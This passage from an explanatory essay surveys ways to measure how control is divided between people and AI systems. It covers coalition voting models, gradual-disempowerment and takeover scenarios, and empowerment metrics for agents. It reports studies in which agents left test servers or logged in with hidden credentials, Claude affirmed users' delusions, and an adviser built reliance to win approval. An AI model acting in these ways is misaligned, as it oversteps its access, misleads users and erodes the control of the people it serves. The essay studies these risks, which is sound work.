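| 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The first replacement removes six of the ten all-human coalitions, even though the AI members can't decide anything on their own until they have three seats. A Banzhaf index wouldn't reflect any of these changes, because it is 3/8 for every member in every row.

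Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider minimum requirements for human presence in decisive coalitions in areas such as democratic government, military applications and critical infrastructure. The strength of such a rule depends on the minimum it sets. If every decisive coalition must include at least one person, the human members can block any decision by all opposing it, but they may be unable to pass one without the AI members' support.

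### One coalition that decides everything

In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Arrow's theorem, a classic result in social choice theory, shows how requiring consistent decisions can lead to such a coalition even without AI.

Suppose three people on a hospital board rank three projects:

- Ana prefers the clinic, then the scanner, then the ward.
- Ben prefers the scanner, then the ward, then the clinic.
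- Carla prefers the ward, then the clinic, then the scanner.

Two of the three members prefer the scanner to the ward, two prefer the ward to the clinic, and two prefer the clinic to the scanner. Each option therefore loses a majority vote to one of the others.

Kenneth Arrow looked for a rule that would always produce a consistent ranking of three or more options, whatever the members' preferences. The rule had to follow the members whenever they were unanimous, and to rank any two options only by how members ranked those two. Suppose Ana and Ben are decisive together under such a rule, and so are Ben and Carla. The board must then rank the scanner above the ward and the ward above the clinic. To be consistent, it must also rank the scanner above the clinic, although only Ben wants that. A further step shows that Ben gets his way on every other pair too.

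The same argument applies to any two decisive coalitions, so the members they share are always decisive by themselves. Repeating the argument leaves a single minimal coalition. Under all of Arrow's conditions, that coalition is one person, a dictator. *Graph Aggregation* (2016) also covers weaker conditions, under which the minimal coalition may have several members. The decisive coalitions are then exactly that group and every larger group that contains it.

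The theorem doesn't imply that AI will push committees towards the end state. Majority rule avoids that state by allowing the committee's preferences to form circles. Ana and Ben's fund was already in the end state before they gave the AI a vote, because the two of them were its only minimal coalition. The end state is a loss of human control only if the coalition contains too few people, or none.

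An all-AI coalition that decided everything, including who may join, could keep people out permanently. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux explains that the AI systems would then have to choose to return power, and people would keep any remaining power only at the systems' discretion. Boudreaux adds that people might no longer have the skills to take back control, and that removing AI from so many decision-making structures would be costly. These practical reasons, more than the theorem, support the claim that the loss would be hard to reverse.

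### Institutions that stop needing people

People also influence institutions in which they have no vote. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on human work and cooperation. In the United States, about 60 percent of GDP goes to workers, whose spending influences what companies produce. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. States funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

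Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies and governments to replace people with AI even if no AI system seeks power. Suppose a ruler can enforce an unpopular order only if at least 6 of 11 army units obey. The ruler and any six commanders form a minimal coalition. Each time the ruler replaces a unit with drones that always obey and have no aims of their own, the ruler needs one commander fewer. After six replacements, the ruler can enforce the order without any commander's support, even though no one has been outvoted.

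In this example power passes to a person, but Kulveit and colleagues think that much of it could also pass to AI systems, whose work may be too fast and complex for people to oversee. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI for advice about which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Efforts to protect people in one area could weaken their position in another. For example, if a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes.

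Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios treat technology as the main force in history and show society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. They include feedback that worsens the problem but none that slows it. Jedlička argues that people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, so the process could branch or reverse. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture against it. Strikes and protests work partly because employers and governments need the people who take part, so Jedlička's objection is strongest for the early stages, before machines can do the strikers' jobs.

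Another critical essay, *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad at all. It argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that an AI that shared their aims might handle difficult problems better and even increase their effective control. It also asks why society couldn't deal with problems as they emerge.

Both points depend on whether people can take the decisions back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. If Ana and Ben let an AI approve grants but can dismiss it at any time, the AI is the only minimal coalition for grants, but Ana and Ben still control who approves them. An analysis that looked only at grants would greatly exaggerate their loss of control. Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend testing whether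 an organisation could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping people with the necessary expertise.

Giving everyone a personal AI representative might help people keep up. In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit (2025) expects this to help but not be enough, because companies and states would have representatives too. Those representatives would probably be more capable, and could work together more easily than millions of assistants with different users. Kulveit thinks people would also need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens.

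### Human votes on machine advice

An AI with no vote can still choose the result if it sets the agenda. Suppose it does this for the hospital board, which votes on two projects and then votes between the winner and the third. If the board starts with the scanner and the ward, the scanner wins and then loses to the clinic. If it starts with the ward and the clinic, the scanner wins overall, and if it starts with the clinic and the scanner, the ward wins overall. The AI can bring about any of the three outcomes, so it has log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of empowerment, even though every minimal coalition still consists of two people.

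This requires members to vote for what they prefer at each stage instead of planning ahead, and it requires their preferences to form a circle. If two of the three had the same favourite, that option would win in any voting order. But an AI that drew up the list of options could leave the favourite off. Boudreaux points out that people may never learn about options that an AI has excluded.

Advice can have a similar effect. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports an experiment in which 50 specialists in inferring causes from data analysed a policy with the help of an AI agent and then recommended whether to continue it. Without the specialists' knowledge, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour for each of four analytical decisions and for the recommendation. The specialists chose the agent's option in 86 percent of the analytical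 decisions, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

The agent's view on the final recommendation had a much smaller effect, which was not statistically significant. But its randomly chosen views on the analytical decisions alone predicted 82 percent of the recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common recommendation. Only 15 percent of the specialists mentioned the agent when explaining their choices. Following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake, since both options were defensible. Still, each specialist would count as the sole decision-maker in a coalition model based on formal authority.

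Voting can magnify this influence. If five people consult the same AI and each independently adopts its view 86 percent of the time, a majority will adopt it 98 percent of the time. If the AI instead had one of the five votes and the other four members voted at random, its choice would win only 69 percent of the time. The 98 percent figure assumes that committee members would defer as often as the specialists did, and discussion among them could raise or lower that rate.

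Degree of responsibility can reflect advice if the causal model includes it. Suppose three people follow an AI's recommendation and vote 3 to 0. A model that contains only the votes gives each person a degree of 1/2 and leaves out the AI. If the model also includes the recommendation, and the opposite recommendation would have reversed all three votes, the AI has a degree of 1 and each person still has 1/2.

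Voting records can't establish what people would have done with different advice. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, and is working with colleagues on "agency audits" to assess how new models might affect human decision-making. A low override rate, like a low human share in ResQu, doesn't prove that people are deferring to the machine. An audit could check whether they are by varying the advice at random, as Herdagdelen and colleagues did.

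## Language-model assistants and their users

Most people who ask an AI for advice today use an assistant built on a language model, a program trained to predict text. These models can also act as agents that browse websites, run software and write code. Some researchers have measured how much these agents control, and others have studied how they affect the people who use them.

### Estimating an agent's empowerment from text

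*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) estimates effective empowerment, the information an agent's actions carry about a randomly chosen later state. In a small grid world, a program can find this by counting how often each action leads to each state. Counting fails with text because the same state can have many descriptions. The program would count "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as two different states.

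Their method, EELMA, first converts each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that mean similar things. It then learns two scores from records of what agents did. Both scores rate how well a later text fits what came before, but only one of them takes the agent's action into account. The estimate is the average difference:

empowerment ≈ average of [score(situation, action, later text) − score(situation, later text)]

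The difference approximates the logarithm of how many times more likely the later text becomes once the action is known. If knowing which link an agent clicked makes a certain page four times as likely, that step contributes log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The calculation doesn't use the agent's goal or reward.

Song and colleagues checked EELMA on a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could also calculate empowerment directly. The rank correlation between EELMA's estimates and the directly calculated values was between 0.80 and 0.94. When they reworded the descriptions of the grid, the typical error was 0.30 bits for counting and 0.05 bits for EELMA.

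They then compared four models on simulated websites. On three of the four kinds of site, agents with more empowerment tended to do better at their tasks, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. There was no such relation on the fourth, a shop, perhaps because the hard part of the tasks there was reasoning about prices. Across all the sites together, the correlation was 0.39, still higher than for simple measures of how varied an agent's behaviour was.

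Some agents had high empowerment scores but did badly at their tasks. In a retail customer service test, small models invented invalid commands, and the variety of error messages they triggered counted as control. On a copy of the forum Reddit, Qwen2.5 scored highly because it left the test server for outside websites, such as the real Reddit, in 40 percent of its runs. Song and colleagues treat this as a weakness of empowerment as a measure of skill, but it seems to be a strength when the aim is to detect agents that control more than they should.

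In a further test, the researchers changed a shop's administration site so that agents had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, logged in on 137 of 182 runs when it could remember its previous step. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. (True mutual information can't be negative, so the minus sign is an error of the approximation.) The agents received no reward for logging in, so a monitor could use the same method, without a list of dangerous actions, to detect an agent gaining access. But these agents needed to log in to do their job, and a stolen password would probably produce the same increase, so the monitor would still need information about what each agent was allowed to do.

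Song and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out an agent's influence on other agents' beliefs and decisions. For an assistant that mainly talks to people, this influence may be most of its power.

### An assistant that stops at the next decision

A coding assistant often suggests a large block of code that is right except for one wrong assumption, which the programmer then has to find and fix. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained an assistant to stop before it has to make such an assumption. Their method, Empower, takes a program that someone has already written, cuts it off at a random point and trains the assistant to write the longest continuation for which

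−log₂ p(continuation) < η

Here p is the probability that a language model gives to the whole continuation, and η is a threshold. With η at 0.32, the continuation must have a probability above 2^(−0.32), or 80 percent. Suppose the next four pieces of code have probabilities of 99, 95, 98 and 50 percent. The first three together have a probability of 92 percent, but adding the fourth lowers it to 46 percent, so the assistant learns to stop after three and leave the fourth to the programmer.

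Predictability limits empowerment because an action can't carry more information about the future than there is uncertainty about the action itself. Someone typing predictable code therefore has little effective empowerment at that moment, and loses little by letting the assistant type it. But an unpredictable action doesn't always give a person much empowerment, since the name of a variable may be hard to predict and make no difference to the program. Letting the assistant write whatever is predictable can also hide real choices. If nearly everyone keeps a default setting, the assistant will fill it in, even though changing it might matter a lot to a few people.

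Ellis and colleagues first tested the assistant with another language model acting as the programmer, which could accept or reject each suggestion and then add a little code of its own. The table shows how many of 554 competition problems the simulated programmer solved with this assistant and with one trained to write the next 20 tokens (words or parts of words) every time.

| Simulated programmer | Assistant's underlying model | Fixed length | Empower | Rise |
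|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 9.7% | 28.2% | 191% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 16.7% | 21.8% | 31% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 14.5% | 24.9% | 72% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 7.0% | 17.6% | 151% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 17.8% | 107% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 8.8% | 17.0% | 93% |

The paper's abstract gives an average rise of 192 percent, but the six rows average about 107 percent, and only the first comes close to 192. Empower did better than every alternative in all six pairings, though in the second row its lead over an untrained assistant limited to 10 tokens, which reached 19.8 percent, is too small to be conclusive. The tables don't include a programmer working alone, so they compare the assistants with each other but don't measure how much any of them helped.

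Eighteen people then each worked on one of two Python problems, for 25 minutes alone and 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One assistant was Empower, and the other was an untrained assistant limited to 20 tokens. Neither the participants nor the researcher knew which was which.

| | Empower | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
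| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The preference for Empower was statistically significant (p = 0.015), as were the differences in acceptance and deletion. More people also found its suggestions relevant, but that difference wasn't significant. Empower had fewer deletions, but its suggestions were also only about half as long as the other assistant's. If accepted suggestions were of average length, people deleted a larger share of the text they accepted from Empower (about 22 percent) than from the other assistant (about 16 percent).

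The assistant in the user study was also much less strict about leaving decisions to people. After a pilot, the researchers set η to 4, which allows any continuation with a probability above about 6 percent, so a training example could run through three 50-50 choices before it stopped. People clearly liked an assistant that interrupted them less, but the study didn't measure whether they had more control over the finished program.

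### Disempowerment in real conversations

Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, has looked for loss of control in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not truly their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A person can be disempowered in this sense without losing any empowerment. In the paper's example, someone who cares about a forest asks an AI to draft a public comment on a plan to clear it, and submits a draft that doesn't express their view. Their empowerment is intact because they could have written their own comment, but their wishes didn't decide what they submitted. Harms's measure of power comes closer to capturing this kind of loss.

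A transcript seldom shows what a person truly values, so the researchers mainly rated *disempowerment potential*, or whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to such distortions. They analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025, using a tool that hides individual conversations from researchers. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". For beliefs, "severe" includes confirming a user's delusions. For actions, it means the user hands over many decisions in different parts of life. The table combines the paper's figures with those in Anthropic's summary of it.

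| What might be distorted | Mild potential | Moderate | Severe | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with under 1 percent of those about software. In the worst cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were the targets of conspiracies, or wrote messages that users sent to partners and relatives and then regretted. Users mostly asked for this help and accepted it without objection. They gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to others. Approval was below average where there were signs that someone had acted against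 their own values, but people who had adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations highly.

Among user-rated conversations, those with disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not determine why. Users may have changed or become more willing to discuss personal problems, and the people who leave ratings may also have changed.

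The rates could be too high. If the rating model wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, that alone would explain about two thirds of the severe cases of distorted belief. The researchers report that over 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. The rates could also be too low, because the screening step missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations and people who regret taking advice may never come back to tell the assistant. The study also has no baseline, so it can't show whether these users would have had more accurate beliefs, or sent wiser messages, if they had asked a friend or nobody at all.

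Benchmarks, which test models on prepared conversations, also suggest that problems occur mainly in personal advice. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), advice drifted away from the user's goal in 14.1 percent of test cases about relationships and 2.8 percent of those about law. Models in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) met only 47.1 percent of the criteria for giving information in a way that preserves the user's autonomy. These results describe how models behave and don't directly measure what real users lose.

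### Why heavy use is weak evidence of lost power

People who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic. Hours of use do not measure how much control people have given up, because delegating work can increase a person's empowerment. Suppose a programmer can build any one of four programs in a month by hand, or any one of 64 with an agent. Her empowerment rises from 2 bits to 6 when she uses the agent, although she no longer writes any code.

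Sharma and colleagues similarly don't count losing a skill as disempowerment if the person doesn't need it to see the world accurately or to act on their values. On this definition, someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation is not disempowered. Their data can't settle whether the same is true of programming skills, because the screening removed purely technical conversations as irrelevant. The low rate they report for software therefore partly reflects that assumption.

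How often people approve or take part in each step is also weak evidence of how control is divided. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes another Anthropic study, in which experienced users let the agent run without approving each action but interrupted it more often. Their control would seem to fall if measured by approvals but rise if measured by interruptions. *Who Takes the Lead?* (2026) argues that an agent may rely less on a person because that is the right division of labour. In its maze experiment, a model could move its own character or give the move to a human partner. On first decisions, no model gave the human a move without also recommending a direction, so the model still had a say in where to go even when the human was often involved.

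Usage figures don't show what would happen if the AI were gone. If the programmer can still build her four programs by hand, she has 2 bits of robust control, and the other 4 are at the discretion of the agent and the company that runs it. If she has forgotten how, all 6 bits are at their discretion. Her usage would be the same in both cases, but a researcher could tell them apart by taking the agent away for a while. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) describes a similar study, in which 11 office workers and other professionals in South Korea went without language models for four working days and kept a diary of each time they wanted one. A test of power would also have to record what participants could still get done.

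### Measuring both sides of the same interaction

None of these studies measures a person's control and an AI's control over the same outcome. The nearest work measures influence in conversation. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), 266 people considered controversial topics, some by debating with a chatbot and others by reading a fixed statement. People's opinions hardly changed, while the chatbot's responses moved noticeably towards the person's view. Giving the chatbot personal information about the person increased both shifts.

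People had more influence than the chatbot by this measure, but that doesn't mean they had more power. In Sharma and colleagues' data, chatbots most often distorted users' beliefs by agreeing with them too readily. A chatbot that gives way to a deluded user is highly responsive but leaves the user worse off.

Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, measure one speaker's influence on another in bits, by calculating how much better a language model predicts a speaker's next words when it is also given what the other speaker said earlier. This is close to directed information. In 300 conversations in which one person asked another to give to charity, influence averaged 1.70 bits per token from the persuader to the listener and 0.05 in the other direction. Goodall and colleagues suggest using the measure on conversations between people and AI, but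 haven't yet done so. The results would need careful interpretation. A good assistant's answer depends heavily on the question, so the user would appear dominant even if they then did whatever the answer recommended.

A measure of relative power would have to include what happens after the conversation, such as which program gets built or which message gets sent. EELMA's formula could in principle be used for both the user and the assistant, since it works for anybody's actions. But the result would depend on what counts as the situation. In the case of the machine that obeys one of four random commands, the person's command carries 2 bits of information about the outcome. The machine's action also carries 2 bits if the record of its situation leaves out the command, but none if the record includes it, because the action is then completely predictable.

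Some outcomes can't be divided into a human part and an AI part. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) proposes splitting the information about a joint result into what only the human supplies, what only the AI supplies, what both supply, and what comes only from the combination. If both switches of the staircase lamp are set at random, the position of one switch gives no information about whether the lamp is on, but the two positions together determine it, so the whole bit of information comes from the combination.

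Logs, like voting records, also can't show whether one party persuaded the other or both would have made the same choice anyway. Researchers would have to randomly vary the person's instructions and the assistant's proposals, then withdraw the assistant to see what the person can do alone, and later ask people whether they got what they wanted. The power metric in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* can include what people know about an AI's actions, but researchers would have to measure that knowledge too. Even then, the results would cover only the user, not the people who receive the messages or the institutions that come to need fewer people.

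The companies that run the assistants own most of the necessary records. Outside researchers can use the analyses those companies publish, or public datasets that are skewed towards casual use, but Anthropic concedes that neither is enough. It has run a pilot in which three outside institutions designed their own studies of Claude usage data. This approach could help researchers study the logs, but the experiments would need users who agree to take part.

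## The measures compared on one example

A case small enough to work out by hand allows all the measures to be applied to the same outcome. A person has four buttons, each of which orders one of four outcomes. They want exactly one of the outcomes, each with equal probability, and normally press its button. Four machines respond as follows:

- Machine A has no way to refuse an order.
- Machine B obeys every order but could refuse.
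- Machine C always talks the person into pressing button 1, whatever they want, and then obeys. Like A, it can't refuse.
- Machine D can't refuse either, but it carries out the order only three times in four. Otherwise it produces one of the other three outcomes at random.

| Measure | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0.79 bits |
| Effective empowerment | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits | 0.79 bits |
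| Individual power (ζ = 2, no discounting) | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits | 1.17 bits |
| Dependence on the principal's values | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Worst-case empowerment | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits | 0.79 bits |

*Empowerment* assumes the best possible use of the buttons. With A, B and C, each of the four buttons always leads to a different outcome, so empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. C gets the full 2 bits because its user could press buttons 2 to 4, even though they never do. With D, knowing which button was pressed still leaves ¾ log₂ (4/3) + ¼ log₂ 12 = 1.21 bits of uncertainty about the outcome, so empowerment is 2 − 1.21 = 0.79 bits.

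*Effective empowerment* is calculated from the buttons the person actually presses. With A, B and D, they press all four equally often, which is the best use of the buttons, so effective empowerment equals empowerment. With C, they always press button 1, so their action carries no information.

*Individual power* is the logarithm of the sum of the squared chances of attaining each goal. With A and B, these chances are all 1, so the result is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. With C, the chance is 1 if the person wants outcome 1 and 0 otherwise, which gives log₂ 1 = 0 bits. With D, each chance is ¾, which gives log₂ (4 × 9/16) = 1.17 bits.

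*Dependence on the principal's values* is the chance of getting the wanted outcome when the person acts on their own wish, minus the chance when they act on an unrelated wish. The first chance is 1 with A and B, ¼ with C and ¾ with D. The second is ¼ with every machine, so the measure is ¾ for A and B, 0 for C and ½ for D.

*Worst-case empowerment* is the least empowerment the machine could leave the person with. B could refuse everything, which would leave 0 bits. The other machines have no choice about orders, and D's mistakes are faults rather than decisions, so their values are the same as for empowerment.

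All five measures detect D's mistakes. Only worst-case empowerment detects that B could refuse, and only effective empowerment, individual power and dependence on values detect C's persuasion, so none of the five detects all three losses. POWER would follow the same pattern as empowerment. If each outcome has a random reward between 0 and 1, the person has a POWER of 0.8 with A, B and C and 0.7 with D.

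### Why the measures agree about mistakes

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, uses an ordering that helps explain this pattern. A person has at least as much power in one situation as in another if they could bring about every future in the first that they could bring about in the second. Measures that never fall when a person's set of achievable futures expands can disagree only about pairs of situations that this ordering leaves unranked. A person with machine A could imitate D by rolling dice and sometimes pressing the wrong button on purpose, but a person with D can't imitate A, so A ranks above D. A, B and C offer the same futures until someone specifies what else the machine might do or how the person will respond to it.

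The mistakes still affect the measures differently. Suppose D's mistakes always produce the next outcome in the list instead of a random one. Empowerment rises from 0.79 to 1.19 bits because the mistakes are more predictable. Individual power and dependence on values don't change, because they reflect only how often the person would get what they want.

A machine that ignored the buttons and picked an outcome at random would fulfil a quarter of wishes, as C does, but it would leave the person with an individual power of −2 bits rather than 0 bits. An appendix to *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* suggests an interpretation in which nature has all the power over a random outcome, and neither the person nor nature has any power over a fixed one.

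### Refusal and persuasion

A and B differ only in what the machine could do. On the republican view that Hamilton applies to AI, B's user is less free because B could interfere, even if it never refuses an order. A record of a year's use couldn't reveal the difference, because both machines would have obeyed every order. Salge and colleagues distinguish a person's actual empowerment from an estimate based on a model of the world, which may be wrong. A user who mistook B for A would overestimate their worst-case empowerment by 2 bits, and only an inspection of the machine could correct the mistake.

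When choosing their moves, Shah and colleagues' agents assumed that other agents do nothing. This assumption would also distinguish A from B. For B, doing nothing means refusing, so its user would again have 0 bits.

With C, the loss comes from what the person does. Oberman studies this kind of loss when an AI can only give advice. A person follows the advice in a fraction ε of their choices and otherwise acts as they would have without it. Their power is what they can guarantee whatever the adviser recommends. With machine A and such an adviser, they could guarantee the outcome they want with probability 1 − ε. C's user always follows the advice, so ε is 1 and they can guarantee nothing. This is true even if they want outcome 1, because the worst possible adviser would name another button.

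Oberman's calculation covers only advice, but it could be extended to refusals. The guaranteed chance of getting the wanted outcome would then be 1 with A, 0 with B, 0 with C and ¾ with D, so the measure would detect all three losses. However, B and C would get the same score, even though B's user always gets what they want and C's user gets it only a quarter of the time. An adviser that always named the button the person would have chosen anyway would also score 0 if the person had stopped checking. Oberman accepts this result because the person couldn't resist if the adviser started giving bad advice, and he measures the help the person actually receives separately.

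The result for C may also depend on when someone measures it, because reliance can grow with use. In one of Oberman's examples, an adviser seeks approval and can send messages that build reliance. Each such message lowers the adviser's approval by 0.1 points and makes the person follow its advice in 1 percent of the choices they still make independently. Greater reliance brings more approval later. If reliance returns to zero after every session, the adviser's best strategy includes no such messages in sessions of up to 15 rounds but does include them in sessions of 16 rounds. A test with short sessions could therefore miss the problem.

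### Three more machines

None of the next three machines can refuse an order, but each causes a different kind of loss. The first talks the person into pressing a random button each time. The second has crossed wires, so each button produces the next outcome in the list, and the person doesn't notice. The third changes the person's wishes so that they always want outcome 1.

| Measure | Random persuasion | Crossed wires | Changed wishes |
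|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Effective empowerment | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Individual power (ζ = 2) | −2 bits | no finite value | 2 bits |
| Dependence on the principal's values | 0 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| Worst-case empowerment | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |

Effective empowerment detected C's persuasion only because C always recommends the same button. If the recommendation varied, the person's presses would vary too, and each press would still determine the outcome. The measure would count this variation as the person's control, unless the calculation treated the advice as part of the situation in which the person acts.

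With crossed wires, the person never gets what they want. Individual power has no finite value because every chance of success is zero and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues showed that measures based only on information can't detect this fault.

Only effective empowerment responds to the machine that changes people's wishes. But it would also be 0 bits for someone with machine A who had always wanted outcome 1, so it doesn't distinguish manipulation from a settled preference. Individual power and dependence on values both cover every wish a person might have, so changing their actual wish doesn't affect either measure. Oberman leaves changes in what people want to future work.

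Measures that consider every possible wish also fall when a person loses an outcome they would never choose. Suppose machine A loses the ability to produce outcome 4, and button 4 now produces outcome 3. For someone who only ever wants outcome 1 or 2, empowerment and individual power both fall from 2 bits to 1.58, and dependence on values falls from 0.75 to 0.5. Effective empowerment stays at 1 bit, which seems closer to how such a person would describe the change. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* mentions a compromise in which the machine gradually learns what a person wants and gives more weight to their more likely goals. The measured loss would then be smaller, but the machine could be wrong about what the person wants.

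If machine A hid every outcome from the person, empowerment in its original form would fall to zero, because it counts only effects that the person can perceive. Individual power and dependence on values would not change.

### The baseline

The table for A to D gives levels of control, and measuring a loss requires something to compare them with. Yang and colleagues subtract a person's effective empowerment under the AI being tested from its value under a reference AI. The result depends heavily on that reference:

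| Reference | Loss with A | Loss with B | Loss with C | Loss with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 0 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits | 1.21 bits |
| Machine that ignores the buttons and acts at random | −2 bits | −2 bits | 0 bits | −0.79 bits |

With the second reference, C has taken nothing from the person, and D has empowered them. Yang and colleagues' definition also requires the person to follow the same policy in both cases. For C, that policy must include how the person responds to persuasion. If the policy were "always press button 1", the person would have no effective empowerment with machine A either, and C would appear to have done no harm.

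Dependence on values subtracts a baseline, the chance of success when the person acts on an unrelated wish. Oberman compares what a person attains with what they could have attained without the adviser. By that standard, C reduces the person's chance of getting the outcome they want from 1 to 0.25, a loss of 0.75.

### The machine's own power

None of the five measures includes the machine's own power. If B knows which button the person pressed, it can carry out the order or refuse, so it has 1 bit of empowerment over the result. C has 2 bits if it could talk the person into pressing any of the buttons. A and D have none, because they make no choices. The person has 1.21 bits less with D than with A because chance determines part of the outcome, and the machine gains nothing.

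With C, the person and the machine each have 2 bits of empowerment, although the outcome can carry only 2 bits in total. The person's figure rests on the assumption that the person is free to ignore the machine, while the machine's rests on the incompatible assumption that the person will do what it says.

Coupled empowerment includes the machine's own power, so it can give a higher score to a machine that has more power over the person. Suppose both parties can see the result, and a designer scores the machines with the weights of the 2016 game companion (0.5 for the person's empowerment, 0.2 for the machine's and 0.3 for transfer empowerment). A scores 1.0, B scores 1.5, C scores 2.0 and D scores 0.40. B scores higher than A because it can refuse, and C scores higher still because it can talk the person into anything. Guckelsberger and colleagues designed the formula to choose a character's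 next move, not to compare machines, but these scores illustrate the danger of adding an AI's power to a person's.

Oberman instead keeps the two separate and measures an adviser's power by how far it could move events away from the course the person would have taken alone. On a scale from 0 to 1, C would score 1 and A would score 0. D would also score 0, because its mistakes aren't under its control. If refusals counted as well as advice, B would score 1. The measure does not distinguish help from harm, because it is meant to show how much damage the AI could do.

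### A second person

Machine A gives its user the highest score on every measure, but we can't tell from those scores whether anyone else has a say. Suppose Maya and Noah share a room, and the four outcomes are the combinations of heating on or off and window open or shut. Each wants one combination, chosen at random and independently of the other's. The machine can't refuse, but it needs a rule for handling two sets of orders. It could obey only Maya, let Maya control the heating and Noah the window, or toss a coin each time to decide whose whole order to carry out.

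In each cell of the table, Maya's value comes first.

| Measure | Only Maya decides | One feature each | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting the wanted combination | 100%, 25% | 50%, 50% | 62.5%, 62.5% |
| Empowerment (bits) | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.45, 0.45 |
| Individual power (bits, ζ = 2) | 2, −2 | 0, 0 | 0.64, 0.64 |
| Dependence on the person's values | 0.75, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.375, 0.375 |

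The best rule depends on the measure and on how its values are added up. Total empowerment is 2 bits when only Maya decides and when each controls one feature, but 0.90 bits with the coin toss. This ranking depends on what the two can see. If they also learn whose order the machine followed, each has 1 bit with the coin toss, so all three rules have the same total.

Dependence on values adds up to 0.75 both when only Maya decides and with the coin toss, but to 0.5 when each controls one feature. The inequality-averse total from *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, with ξ = 1, is −2.09 when only Maya decides, −1 when each controls one feature and −0.36 with the coin toss. This measure therefore ranks the coin toss highest, although the coin toss has the lowest total empowerment if the two see only the result.

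Giving both people equal weight, as Yang and colleagues did, wouldn't settle the matter either. If Noah mainly wants to be sure the window is open, he will prefer to control it himself. If he cares only about getting the right combination, he will do better with the coin toss, even though Maya's orders will sometimes override his.
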